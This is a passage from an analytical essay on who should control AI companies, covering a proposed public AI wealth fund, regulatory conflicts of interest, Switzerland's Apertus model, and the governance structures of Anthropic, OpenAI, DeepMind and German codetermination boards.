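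The argument from shared knowledge also applies to far more than AI. Every drug company and car maker depends on centuries of other people's discoveries. The economist Herbert Simon reasoned in 2000 that people in rich countries owe most of their income to knowledge and institutions they inherited, and he used this to defend a high tax on everybody's income. His reasoning does not easily justify public ownership of one particular industry. Sanders adds that the companies took creative work without permission. If they did, they owe compensation to its creators, and a payment to every American would be a strange way to provide it.

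A better argument for public votes is that AI companies make decisions that could endanger or impoverish people who have no say in them. That would be true even if the companies had paid for every sentence they used as training data.

### A treasury that owns what it regulates

A government that owns shares in AI companies has a financial stake in how it regulates them. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier make this their main objection to the fund. They expect a government that profits from AI companies to relax rules, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it suits the purpose.

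Suppose a safety rule would cost AI companies $60 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm to the public. A treasury that owned no shares and ignored the companies' losses would count a gain of $20 billion. If it owned half of the shares, it would also lose $30 billion on them and count a net loss of $10 billion.

In this case the shares lead to a better decision. The rule costs society $40 billion more than it saves, but a treasury without shares overlooks this because the cost falls on others. A treasury that owns half of the companies bears part of that cost, so it takes it into account. Ownership might also discourage popular but wasteful measures, such as a ban on data centres passed mainly because many voters dislike chatbots.

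But treasuries also overlook harm. Suppose the rule would really prevent $80 billion of harm, of which officials notice only $20 billion.

| | Treasury without shares | Treasury with half of the shares | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule prevents $20 billion of harm, and officials notice all of it. | +20 | −10 | −40 |
| The rule prevents $80 billion of harm, and officials notice a quarter of it. | +20 | −10 | +20 |

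The treasury's own figures are the same in both rows, but now the shares turn a good decision into a bad one. More generally, let *H* be the harm a rule prevents and *K* its cost to the companies. Society gains if *H* is greater than *K*. A treasury that owns a fraction *s* of the companies and notices a fraction *q* of the harm supports the rule if

*q* × *H* > *s* × *K*.

This gives the right answer every time only if *s* equals *q*. A treasury that owns half the shares and notices a quarter of the harm will accept a rule only if it prevents at least two dollars of harm for each dollar it costs.

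Officials are least likely to notice harm that falls on foreigners, builds up slowly or would come from a kind of disaster that has never happened. Several of the most serious worries about AI fit this description, so a large public stake would probably weaken regulation where it matters most. It would probably also weaken regulation where profits come from overcharging. A rule that moves $60 billion from the companies back to their customers destroys no wealth, but officials who looked only at the value of the treasury's shares would see a $30 billion loss.

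Nathan Sanders and Schneier want to avoid the conflict by taxing AI companies instead, for example on the energy their data centres use. That reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a rule that cut profits by $60 billion would cost the treasury up to $12.6 billion even if the government owned no shares. A government that depended on an energy tax would also have a reason to want more data centres.

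They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate action. Norway's case is evidence about taxes as much as share ownership. The state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but it also takes 78 per cent of oil profits in tax. Its sovereign wealth fund is separate, buys only foreign assets and may not hold more than 10 per cent of a listed company's votes. Bernie Sanders's fund would own half of each company it held, all in one industry, and could not sell its shares. A government with stakes that large would have much more reason to protect the companies than Norway's fund has to protect any of its holdings.

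A government's voting stake in a company doesn't guarantee that the company will behave well. The German state of Lower Saxony has about 20 per cent of the votes at Volkswagen and two seats on its supervisory board, yet the company fitted about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. That October, Lower Saxony's premier sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech about the scandal before giving it. Public ownership may not have caused the cheating, since carmakers without a state shareholder have cheated too.

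*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how government-owned and private organisations complied with American clean air and safe drinking water laws. The government-owned ones broke the rules significantly more often and were less likely to be penalised. For example, public power plants and hospitals were on average 9 per cent more likely to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act. These differences appeared even though the regulators did not profit from the plants they inspected. Konisky and Teodoro explain them by the political cost of punishing a fellow government agency.

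A fund could reduce these conflicts by keeping its stakes small, giving its managers no role in regulation and publishing every contact with officials who write the rules. Small stakes carry little power, though, so keeping them small suits a fund meant to share profits much better than one meant to control companies.

### Objections from right and left

Kimball (2026), a critic on the right, warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan would give the government incentives to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill's ban on bailouts partly addresses this concern, because the fund couldn't give a struggling company cash. But the government could still help the company through generous contracts or rules that keep out competitors. If tens of millions of families depended on the payments, Congress might also repeal the ban.

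Investors could become reluctant to fund new AI companies if they expected to lose half of any that succeeded. An unexpected, one-time levy on existing companies would avoid this, but investors can't know that Congress won't repeat it. The objection is weaker for people who want AI development to slow down, as Bernie Sanders does.

Many socialists doubt that state ownership alone gives the public control. Friedrich Engels, who co-wrote *The Communist Manifesto*, mocked people who thought any state takeover was socialist. By that standard, he wrote in 1880, Napoleon and the Austrian statesman Metternich would count among socialism's founders for nationalising the tobacco trade. A state that owns a factory can treat its workers as any other employer would.

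This objection has some force against the commission. Voters would choose a president, who would nominate members from a list drawn up by Congress, and those members would share control with private investors. This is indirect democratic control in the terms used earlier, because a statute would create the commission and voters could elect a Congress that abolished it. But a voter who disliked how the commission handled one model would have almost no way to object.

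The commission could also increase the president's power over AI. In its dispute with Anthropic, the administration had to use procurement law and export controls against a company that resisted. A president with loyal commissioners would have half the votes at every large American AI company, and might never need to issue a public order. Congress's list of candidates provides some protection, but a party that controlled both Congress and the presidency could choose people who would do as they were told.

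Socialists have proposed more democratic owners than the state. In the 1970s the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner designed funds, run by workers' representatives, that would receive new shares each year worth 20 per cent of large companies' profits. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in the 1980s and abolished it in the early 1990s. Applied to AI companies, Meidner's plan would give more power to their employees, but not to people elsewhere whose jobs AI replaces. A public fund could instead ask a panel chosen by lot to decide how the fund votes on a few important questions, such as whether a company may sell a model for police use.

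### Public AI and Switzerland's Apertus

Public bodies can also build AI and leave the companies in private hands. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier calls for the government to fund models and computing capacity and offer them as a public service, like the postal service. Companies could still sell their own models, but to keep their customers they would have to match the public one on price, quality and ethical standards. The public would decide whether to train on copyrighted work, how to ration computing power when it runs short, and who may use the models for policing or medicine.

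Nathan Sanders and Schneier distinguish this from "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. They describe it as a common sales pitch from technology companies to governments, which then pay for the infrastructure without necessarily controlling it.

Their main example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers published the training data and methods as well as the model, whereas most developers of notable models keep even their training code private. The Apertus team designed the model to respect copyright and the European Union's rules, and trained it on data in more than a thousand languages.

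It was cheap by the industry's standards. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and fragment, or

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train Grok 4, which xAI released two months before the Swiss model, is about eighty times the Swiss figure. Renting enough chips for the Swiss training run would probably have cost less than $20 million. That amount excludes salaries, failed experiments and the cost of the supercomputer, which Switzerland already had.

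Apertus's low cost shows in its performance. Sanders and Schneier concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance tests. When it came out, it roughly matched models Meta had released the year before. Anyone can download it, the telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses, and a non-profit runs a free chat service with it, but its audience is far smaller than ChatGPT's.

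This limits the pressure that a public model can put on companies. In the earlier example, users gained 4 from design A and 6 from design B. If a public body offered B for free, many users would switch and the company would have to respond. But if the public model were less capable, and its version of B were worth only 3 to users, they would stay with A. Outsiders would keep losing 3 as long as the company's customers used A, so a public model can't replace rules about harm to other people.

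Public AI can be useful without being the best. A court or benefits office may care more about being able to inspect a model than about its score in advanced mathematics. Researchers can use an open model to study how training affects behaviour. Under the 1997 economic model, the case for public ownership is also strongest for these uses, because the people affected can't switch and much of the quality is hard to write into a contract. Governments could start with these uses for a small fraction of what the leading companies spend.

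A publicly built model isn't automatically under democratic control. Swiss researchers, not Swiss voters, made most of the decisions about Apertus and wrote the charter of principles that guides its answers on controversial subjects. Schneier wants a transparent and accountable agency to run an American version, but a president could pressure that agency over its model's answers about him. Public broadcasters face the same danger, and some countries protect them with charters, independent boards and funding that ministers can't easily cut. If the model is open, people could also keep using an old version if a government interfered with a new one.

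## Trusts, boards and stakeholder seats in AI companies

Some AI companies have limited their shareholders' power without help from the state, by giving votes to founders, trustees or a foundation. Many European companies have workers on their boards. How well each arrangement protects the public depends on who appoints the people in control, whom they answer to, what they can stop and who can remove them.

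### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this status requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

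The people affected, such as someone who lost a job because of Claude, cannot enforce this duty unless they own enough stock. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and in a listed company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as those of ordinary shareholders. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company between them, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. After doing so,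 four founders would together own about 1 per cent of the company and could still control most of the votes on general matters.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was empty in October. The members then were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

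Employees other than the founders also get special shares, which carry votes only on what the prospectus calls "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, employees' votes could decide a dispute between the founders and the trustees over who should sit on the board.

Separating voting control from financial stakes can improve decisions. In the earlier example, an owner of half the firm would give up the harmful design A only if they valued a dollar for others at more than about 43 cents for themselves. Founders who control the firm but own a tenth of it would bear 0.3 of the shareholders' loss of 3, while everyone else would gain 2.3. They would give up A if they valued that dollar at more than about 13 cents. Trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic", as the company wrote when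 it announced Bernanke's appointment in July. Any concern for outsiders would therefore be enough for them to give up A, though they would also lose no money if they did the job badly.

### A profitable but risky release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would earn billions of dollars, and some of its safety staff think the model could help attackers shut down a power grid. The chief executive wants to release it anyway.

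| Who | What they could do about the release | Who chooses or can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Withhold the model | The board |
| The seven directors | Overrule the chief executive by majority vote | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| The trustees | Replace the four directors they elect | The trustees themselves, unless founders and employees overrule the trust |
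| The founders | Replace the other three directors | Nobody, as long as enough of them remain |
| Ordinary shareholders | Sell their shares, or sue if they own enough | Nobody |
| People who live near the grid | Nothing under the company's rules | Nobody |

The four directors whom the trust elects could stop the release of a dangerous model if they agreed and knew about it in time. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, had found no explicit rule requiring management to leave such a decision to the board.

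Even an empty board seat could affect the outcome of a vote. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. The chief executive would therefore have decided a three-to-three vote on the release.

The trustees have less direct power than the directors. The Wall Street Journal reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They would have to work through the directors they elect. Anthropic must notify the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops thinks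 the purpose is to give those directors time to object. If the trust had to find new directors first, the model might already be in use.

The trust may also be weaker than it looks. Before the prospectus existed, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on unclear terms. The company's charter contained no such power in October, so loops inferred that any mechanism for dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The rules for removing the trust should be public, since people are supposed to rely on it as a safeguard.

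Anthropic's trust should gain influence as the founders leave. Their share of the vote lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then decide general votes, but the trust would still elect most of the board. Directors would start serving staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, so investors would need several years to replace even the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, but thinks its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

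### OpenAI's foundation and the 2023 dismissal

OpenAI's history shows that such arrangements should not be judged by their legal powers alone. In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled the company, and the investors in its commercial arm had no votes. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to quit, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

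Nobody had the legal power to overrule those directors. They lost because OpenAI could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computing power. They had also given the public and the employees little explanation, which made it hard to take their side. The episode doesn't clearly show whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because a later independent review blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about safety.

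In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

If OpenAI had the model in the power-grid example, an internal group would assess the risk and recommend safeguards. Altman or someone he designated would then decide whether to release it, and the committee could block the release. That power is clearer than any in Anthropic's published rules. Using it would also be less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, so it would be less likely to provoke a revolt. But if the committee kept blocking profitable models, employees whose wealth depended on them might threaten to leave again.

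The foundation has a large financial interest in the company it supervises. If a release would add $40 billion to OpenAI's value, halting it would cost the foundation $10.4 billion that it could have spent on charity. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some precautions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

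Elected officials have some influence over OpenAI's foundation but not over Anthropic's trust. An agreement with California's attorney general, who also supervises charities in the state, includes both the foundation's authority over the company's directors and the committee's power to halt releases. Californians elect the attorney general, which gives them limited, indirect control over whether OpenAI keeps its promises, while people in other countries have no such control.

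### DeepMind and Google

Outside oversight is hard to establish when a company's owner doesn't want it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, described several attempts to establish it there in an interview that Masley quotes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. They later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider all its stakeholders, a charter with an ethics and safety mission, and the freedom to spend much of its income on scientific and social projects.

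Meanwhile, Suleyman and his colleagues spent two years setting up an ethics council for Google. By his account, it had nine independent members, who could not block a technology and saw only what the company showed them. Google announced it in March 2019. Campaigners demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people. Three other members stepped down within days, and the council collapsed in about a week. Suleyman says Google's parent company, Alphabet, then abandoned the plan for DeepMind because it feared the same thing would happen again.

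That may be part of the reason, but Alphabet also had an obvious commercial reason to refuse, since the plan would have weakened its control of one of the world's best AI laboratories. Suleyman said of outside oversight that "naturally, power doesn't want that".

The council's collapse also suggests that it is hard to represent the public inside an AI company, because many people hold views that the company's employees find offensive. Suleyman mentioned that about 30 per cent of Americans want abortion to be illegal. If nine Americans were chosen at random, the chance that at least one held that view would be 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 per cent. A council that excluded everyone with such opinions would be more comfortable for the staff, but it could hardly claim to represent the public.

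### Workers on German boards

German law requires large companies to give workers seats on the supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats. The shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides disagree, and the chair has an extra vote to break ties, so shareholders win if they stay united. In companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold a third of the seats.

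In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used a change in the law to measure the effects of giving workers board seats. Small stock corporations had to reserve a third of their seats for workers only if they were founded before August 1994. Comparing firms founded before and after that date, the economists found no effect on wages or on workers' share of the firm's income. If anything, the firms with workers on the board invested more, although critics had feared that owners would invest less if workers could demand a share of the returns.

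Giving workers half of the board seats may have larger effects than giving them a third. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that companies with equal representation were worth about 31 per cent less on the stock market than those with one-third representation. This comparison is less reliable than the one based on the 1994 reform, because companies with equal representation are also larger and may differ in other ways. E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found in 2018 that equal representation protected skilled employees, but not unskilled ones, from layoffs when their industry had a bad year. The skilled employees earned about 3.3 per cent less, as if they were paying for insurance.

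These studies give little reason to expect workers' seats to protect outsiders, though they don't suggest that the seats would ruin an AI company. Workers held half of the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests. Employees of an AI company may have even more reason to favour growth, because many own shares in it. The OpenAI staff who brought Altman back were defending their employer, their colleagues and often their own wealth.

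Employees sometimes take the side of outsiders. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Board seats would give such workers earlier information and a vote, so they would not have to rely on petitions. But they would still decide whether to oppose a project based on their own opinions, and nobody outside the company could vote them out.

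Giving workers board seats also means deciding which workers get a vote. At the German travel company TUI, only about 10,000 of some 50,000 employees worked in Germany, and German law gave the others no vote for the supervisory board. The European Court of Justice upheld this rule in 2017. An AI company that copied it might give a vote to its engineers in San Francisco but not to the people in Kenya or the Philippines who label its data, many of whom work for contractors anyway.

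### Seats for users and the public

A company could instead reserve board seats for people outside it. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), Christopher Stone proposed that a public agency nominate "general public directors" to the boards of large American companies. In 1977, a British government committee led by the historian Alan Bullock recommended that shareholders and workers have equal numbers of directors and jointly choose a smaller third group. Parliament never enacted the plan.

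The number of seats matters more than it might seem. Suppose a board has nine members, each group votes together, and a decision requires five votes.

| Shareholders | Workers | Public | Who can win a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | The shareholders alone |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Any two of the three groups |

If shareholders hold five seats on a nine-seat board, and workers and the public hold two each, the public's votes can never change the result of a majority vote in which each group votes as a bloc. If one shareholder seat goes to the workers, any two groups can form a majority and none can do so alone, so the public has as much voting power as the shareholders. A company that offered the public two seats out of nine could therefore be giving it real power or none, depending on how the other seven are divided.

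Two public directors on a board of nine would still need allies to win a vote. Workers' directors might join them to stop a plan to replace staff with AI. They would be less likely to oppose a profitable product that harmed only outsiders, since workers' pay and shares depend on the profits, and the public's directors would then lose by seven votes to two. They would still have seen the company's risk assessments, which most outsiders never see. But directors usually have to keep such information confidential, so the law would need to let them report a serious danger to a regulator.

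Users could elect some directors, but turnout might be low. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies and promised to accept the result if 30 per cent of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to abolish these votes. About 670,000 people voted on the proposal in December, and 88 per cent opposed it. The site had about a billion users, so a binding result required roughly 300 million votes, which was almost impossible to reach. Facebook abolished the votes.

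Low turnout also makes a seat easier to capture. A political campaign, or the company itself, could mobilise a few hundred thousand users and choose the directors. Choosing directors by lot would avoid this and could include people who are affected by AI but don't use it, as the all-affected principle requires. Directors chosen this way would need time, pay and independent advisers, because the other directors would know far more about the business.

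Some economists oppose stakeholder seats altogether. Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that managers with several objectives effectively have none, because they can defend almost any decision as good for somebody. Shareholders at least agree that they want a higher return. Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that when the people who control a firm want very different things, their disagreements make decisions slow and costly. He noted that successful worker-owned firms tend to have members who do similar work and want similar things.

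Both arguments are strong for ordinary business decisions, such as where to build an office, and they suggest that the public shouldn't vote on everything. They are much weaker for a release that could endanger millions of people. Delay may then be justified, and a board that agrees quickly because nobody represents the people at risk isn't making a better decision. A company could therefore give public directors a vote only on dangerous releases, military sales and other decisions with large effects on outsiders. Someone other than the managers who want to avoid the vote should decide which decisions qualify.

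### Guardians who choose their own successors

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, presents it as a test of whether corporate governance can help AI develop safely. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted its directors to be accountable for balancing profit and the public benefit in decisions with consequences far beyond the company.

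There is a good case for leaving control of AI to independent guardians. A few well-informed people can study a confidential risk assessment that voters could not read. They don't have to raise money or win an election, so they can accept a loss now to prevent a disaster later. They can also consider foreigners, children and future generations, whom national voters may ignore. Because a president doesn't appoint them, they may resist a government that wants AI for surveillance or repression.

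But nothing ensures that the trustees will use their independence well. Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A group that chooses its own members can also become more uniform over time. If trustees decide by simple majority, three who agree can decline to renew the terms of the other two and replace them with allies. The unpublished agreement may contain rules against this, but the public can't check. The trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, but only a small circle of people has any say in who interprets that purpose.

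The governors of the Federal Reserve, which Bernanke used to chair, are also independent, and few people want voters to set interest rates. But the president nominates the governors, the Senate confirms them, the chair testifies before Congress, and Congress can change the law under which they work. They can therefore make unpopular decisions while remaining accountable to the public over time. Anthropic's trustees are just as free from daily pressure, but no public body appoints them or can call them to account.

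A trust like this is not democratic control in the sense used earlier, because it has no defined public whose members vote as equals, and nobody outside the company and the trust can take its power back. It resembles Korinek and Balwit's altruist, except that several people share the role and can correct one another. This arrangement is better than control by a single chief executive or by shareholders who care only about returns, and it may prevent some bad decisions.

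Companies could make their trustees more accountable without giving up the advantages of a trust. They could publish the rules that govern the trust and require trustees to explain publicly why they allowed a risky release. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with commentary from the trust, which is a start, but it is the company's own report about itself. Outsiders could also choose some of the trustees. A panel drawn by lot could pick three of the five, enough that the others couldn't outvote them. The trust would keep its expertise and its independence from investors, but its members would no longer choose all their successors.

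No AI company is likely to offer this voluntarily, for much the same reason that Alphabet refused to give DeepMind independence. A legislature could require it of any company whose models pose serious risks to the public. The government would decide how companies choose their guardians, but would not appoint them or tell them what to do.
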